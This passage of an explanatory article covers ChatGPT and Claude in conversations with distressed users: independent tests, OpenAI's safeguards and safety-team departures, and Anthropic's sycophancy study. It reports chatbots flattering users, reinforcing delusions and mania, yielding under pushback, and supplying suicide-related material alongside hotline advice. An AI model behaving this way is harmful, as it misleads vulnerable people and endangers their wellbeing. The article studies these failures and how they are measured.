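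Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, responded in The New York Times the day after the report and called on the company to prove its claims. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes an earlier blog post in which Adler argued that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". This is a reason to discount the report somewhat, though OpenAI did publish prevalence figures that brought it considerable bad press. The Decoder also pointed to a commercial conflict. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 had described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with a taxonomy that directs users back to their friends.

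OpenAI has since released an open benchmark that others can run, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). It covers everyday problems, such as a difficult relationship, as well as crises. This partly meets Adler's demand, although OpenAI still helped to decide what counts as a good answer.

### What independent tests found

When campaigners reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than GPT-4o, OpenAI answered that their test did not reflect improvements made in early October, according to Futurism. The company later had its own figures to cite, and eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* presented its claim of a 65% to 80% reduction alongside another critical study. Neither OpenAI's objection to the test nor its figures settle the dispute, and it is unclear whether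 outsiders could see the early October improvements for themselves.

For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. A second model played a user drawn into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded each response. Half of the conversations took place in the ChatGPT app, where the research assistants had to copy every message by hand. The other half used the API, the interface for software developers, which is what most researchers test.

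In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5. The two models recommended outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as it went on, which seems better for a user who is getting worse. Yet GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and rarely pushed back. In one conversation, it responded approvingly throughout as the simulated user, still typing, claimed to be calling a crisis line, then riding in an ambulance, then arriving at a hospital.

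Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with results from mid-August. In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviors outnumbered its helpful ones by about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. The dates fit OpenAI's update of 3 October, so the change may well be independent evidence that the update worked. The change also means that a safety test can go out of date within weeks without the testers knowing.

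Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, ran a much larger evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from several companies. The newest models almost never endorsed suicide, but they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The evaluation was independent, but it relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

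The remaining failures tended to occur when the model treated a user's situation as a task to complete. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or stories about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes the model urged the user to seek support and supplied the material in the same reply. A grader who checks only for a hotline number would pass such a reply. OpenAI told Axios that the findings showed "encouraging progress" and that it was doing more work.

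Simulated users may not behave like real ones. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) instead used transcripts from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers gave each model the real conversation up to a certain message and had it write the next reply. Every model showed less delusional and sycophantic behavior than the original chatbots had, but the rates remained high. GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behavior and discouraged violence less when the earlier conversation was longer.

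Even GPT-4o did better in the replay than in the original transcripts, most of which it had produced. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had selected conversations that went badly. They say the original chatbots may have had memories and instructions that the replay lacked, in which case the test understates the danger. They caution against treating a good score as evidence of clinical safety.

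It is unclear how much protection the ChatGPT app adds to that of the model itself. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, and an audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) also found ChatGPT's app safer. But Transluce found that, apart from banners listing crisis resources, apps were not generally safer than APIs. The three studies used different models and prompts, so all their findings may be correct for the conditions they tested.

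### Safeguards around the model

In late 2025, OpenAI changed the ChatGPT product as well as the model. ChatGPT began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines. In September, the company started testing a router that sends sensitive messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them, regardless of which model the user has chosen. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models, trained with deliberative alignment, follow safety rules more consistently.

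Some users who had chosen GPT-4o reacted strongly to the switch. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Nick Turley as saying that routing works message by message and that the switch is temporary. This limits the disruption, but it also means that the system has to recognise distress again in each new message.

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced the same month, let parents link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over. Parents can switch off memory and chat history, and OpenAI promised to notify them when its system detects acute distress. In February 2026 the company announced a similar option that would let adults name a trusted contact.

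OpenAI made a more ambitious change in May 2026, after Vallone had left. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. For example, a user might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday, then ask an apparently harmless question about medication in a new chat on Wednesday. A specially trained model writes the summaries, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had suggested a similar idea to Platformer in October 2025.

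In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. Within single long conversations, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model still failed. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats. The update covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or emotional reliance, which almost by definition develop over many conversations.

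OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and advertised parental notifications for dangerous chats. Testers at the campaign group Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. A parent who has set up the alerts and receives none may reasonably assume that nothing is wrong. The chatbot refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's (2026) *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

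## The departure, the reported reasons and what followed

OpenAI staff learned in October 2025 that Vallone was leaving, the same month the company published its figures on distressed users. The news became public on 24 November, when WIRED reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Vallone was due to leave at the end of the year. On 15 January 2026, Field reported in The Verge that Vallone had joined Anthropic.

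In a July 2026 timeline of safety departures, Gizmodo wrote that Vallone left a year after Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for advanced AI and left in October 2024. That would mean October 2025, but OpenAI's staff only learned of Vallone's departure that month, and Vallone stayed for about two more months.

Vallone announced her departure internally before the seven lawsuits of November 2025, The New York Times' investigation and the "code red" that Altman declared in December over the need to improve ChatGPT, so none of these can have caused it. The Raine family's lawsuit came early enough to have played a part. Turley's target for more daily users and Vallone's announcement both date from October, but reports of the announcement give only the month, so it is unclear which came first.

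The timing of the news, a day after the Times investigation, also influenced the coverage. Gizmodo wrote that ChatGPT's mental health team was "bleeding talent", though Vallone is the only member whose exit the article mentions.

Vallone has said little in public about the move. In one LinkedIn post, Vallone looked back on a year's research on a question with "almost no established precedents". In another, Vallone described plans to work at Anthropic on alignment and on fine-tuning Claude. In the parts the press quoted, Vallone did not criticise OpenAI or give a reason for leaving.

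### Why Vallone may have left

The Financial Times gave the fullest account of the reasons, in an article that The Irish Times republished as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have to ask senior executives for computing time, and several people close to the company said that executives often refused those working on anything other than these models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. According to the article, Vallone left over this shift, as did the vice-president of research, Jerry Tworek, and the economist Tom Cunningham.

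Tworek fits the description well. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know, and people close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for staff and computing power. Cunningham complained instead that OpenAI's economic research was drifting from impartial work towards promoting the company.

A shift of resources towards ChatGPT explains Vallone's departure much less well, because the model policy team worked on ChatGPT itself and should, if anything, have benefited. The work behind the October report doesn't look neglected. The team may still have been short of people or computing time, since neither OpenAI nor the press has said how much of either it had.

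In the same article, two people familiar with Vallone's exit gave a more plausible explanation, saying that the job had become an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

The article quotes only one word from two unnamed people, and it's unclear what they meant. They may have meant that nobody knows how a chatbot should treat an attached user. Even the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI's October report often disagreed, so this would be a fair description of the research and not a criticism of the company. Or they may have meant that OpenAI wanted the same users to depend less on ChatGPT and to use it more often. This seems somewhat likelier, given the growth target that Turley set that autumn, though both could be true.

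Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that long-term research had lost out. He said it still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that extended beyond any single product. If he is right, Tworek's case is weaker than it sounds. But Chen's reply hardly addresses Vallone's case, because the two unnamed people were talking about what the company asked Vallone to do, which has little to do with long-term research.

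At Anthropic, Vallone reports to Jan Leike, according to The Decoder. Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people, until May 2024. Unlike Vallone, he publicly criticized OpenAI when he left, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Fortune (2024) suggested at the time that growing distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic and other rivals recruit researchers.

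Vallone's silence is weak evidence of what she thinks of OpenAI. In July 2026 Business Insider listed eight leaders who had left OpenAI's safety teams, and 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026) relays the list in Chinese. Of the eight, it quotes only Leike attacking OpenAI in particular. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for what was coming. The co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the former safety head Lilian Weng both praised the company as they left. Most people in these jobs leave politely, whatever they think in private, and someone about to join a direct competitor has an extra reason to. Working for Leike also does not mean that Vallone shares his opinion of OpenAI.

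The move may also have been ordinary. Senior researchers often change laboratories, and Vallone had been at OpenAI for three years. Weng went to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and Sutskever started his own company. Vallone went to a competitor, Anthropic, to do similar work, and a researcher can make such a move without a grievance. But Anthropic's appeal better explains the choice of new employer than the decision to leave OpenAI. Journalists have not reported whether Vallone already had an offer in October, when colleagues learned of the departure.

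### What happened to the team

When Vallone left, the model policy team was to report temporarily to Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who had co-authored the rule-based rewards paper with her. Press reports on the team's later history mention no permanent successor, and it is unclear whether model policy still exists under that name. OpenAI kept working on the subject, as its safety summaries of May 2026 show.

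Heidecke stayed at OpenAI about six months longer than Vallone. On 10 July 2026, WIRED reported that he was leaving after a reorganisation that merged the company's safety and research teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

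Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also said safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. A company spokesperson added that good safety decisions depend on understanding what a model can do, and good research decisions depend on understanding the risks.

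Critics replied that a safety team inside a research division has less independence and less power to delay a product. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* sets out both sides fairly. Safety staff who join a project late find most of the important decisions already made, but those who work for the people building the model may find it harder to object.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some support to each side. Closer contact between the two groups might have brought OpenAI's research on emotional reliance into the release decision. But it would not have helped the expert testers much, because managers heard their doubts and overruled them. The testers needed the authority to delay a launch, and in the memo, as the press reported it, Chen does not say who has that authority now.

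The merger continued a trend at OpenAI, which had moved the model behavior team into post-training in August 2025. In February 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and moved the seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By July, OpenAI had absorbed or broken up several of the specialist groups that might have objected to a product for reasons other than its performance. Their work may well have continued elsewhere at OpenAI, but outsiders can no longer easily tell who is responsible for it.

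Other safety leaders left OpenAI in 2026. Aleksander Madry, who had run its preparedness team, left in May. Joshua Achiam, the former leader of mission alignment, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, resigned in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. She was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

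These exits have no single known cause. Achiam said no particular event had prompted the decision to leave, and Heidecke left during a reorganisation of the teams under him. The exits also coincided with a much wider turnover of executives before OpenAI's expected stock market listing, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer. The dispute described in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) is different because OpenAI dismissed the three people involved, who had taken part in the investigation of a hack at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

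Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band whose drummers keep dying, but conceded that there was no direct evidence that the company had pushed Heidecke out to release products faster. There is no direct evidence of this in Vallone's case either. High turnover is still a problem, because writing rules for distressed users takes many small judgments about disputed cases, and a team that keeps losing its leaders is likely to forget the reasons for those judgments.

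### Vallone's work at Anthropic

Vallone's new team had a broader job than model policy. Anthropic says its alignment researchers develop methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and work on its ideal "persona". At OpenAI, emotional reliance was never easy to assign to either model policy or model behavior, because a chatbot's tone is a large part of what people become attached to.

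The move also took Vallone from an approach based on detailed policies to Anthropic's, which relies more on the model's judgment. Vallone has not said publicly which approach works better.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026, lists Vallone among its 24 authors. Anthropic does not say who did what, so the study is evidence that Vallone contributed to the company's research on sycophancy but not that Vallone led it.

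The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier picked out the roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to approach someone they liked. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

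Another classifier checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found Claude sycophantic in 9% of all the conversations, 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations. The published percentages put that number at about 1,100, or a third of all the sycophantic ones.

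In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In other cases, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. These failures are far less serious than the delusions and suicidal thoughts that the model policy team dealt with, but the mechanism is similar, in that the model confirms a belief for which the user has presented selected evidence.

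Anthropic's explanation was that people argue with Claude more about relationships, and that Claude gives way under pressure. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But this can explain only a small part of the problem. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra arguments would raise the rate for relationships by about half a percentage point:

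(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5

The actual gap between relationships and the overall average was 16 points, so most of it must have another source. Anthropic also suggested that Claude hears only one side of the story. That seems a better explanation, because it is true of nearly every conversation about a partner, even when the user never argues.

To reduce the problem, the researchers collected ways users pushed back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. Claude produced two responses to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution. The grading resembles rule-based rewards, except that the grader applied a general account of good behavior instead of a checklist.

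The researchers tested the new model on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model the first part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent within a conversation, so this makes it harder for them to change course. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

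In one example, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Such an answer requires using information from many messages earlier, which is very important when a user is slowly losing touch with reality.

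The evidence has some of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's October report. Anthropic set the standard and its own models did the grading, although staff checked a small sample by hand. The test also draws on earlier models' failures, which favors the newer model. Starting in the middle of a bad conversation makes the test harder but does not remove that advantage. Anthropic is more candid than OpenAI was in acknowledging that many things change between models and that it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

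The researchers also could not tell whether anyone was better off, because they saw only what people typed. About 22% of users mentioned other sources of support, such as friends, family or professionals. Some said they had turned to Claude because they could not find or afford a professional. A reply that recommends seeing one is of little use to them, even if it complies fully with a policy. Anthropic says it plans to build tests for high-stakes advice on health, law, parenting and money, and to interview users about what they did afterwards.
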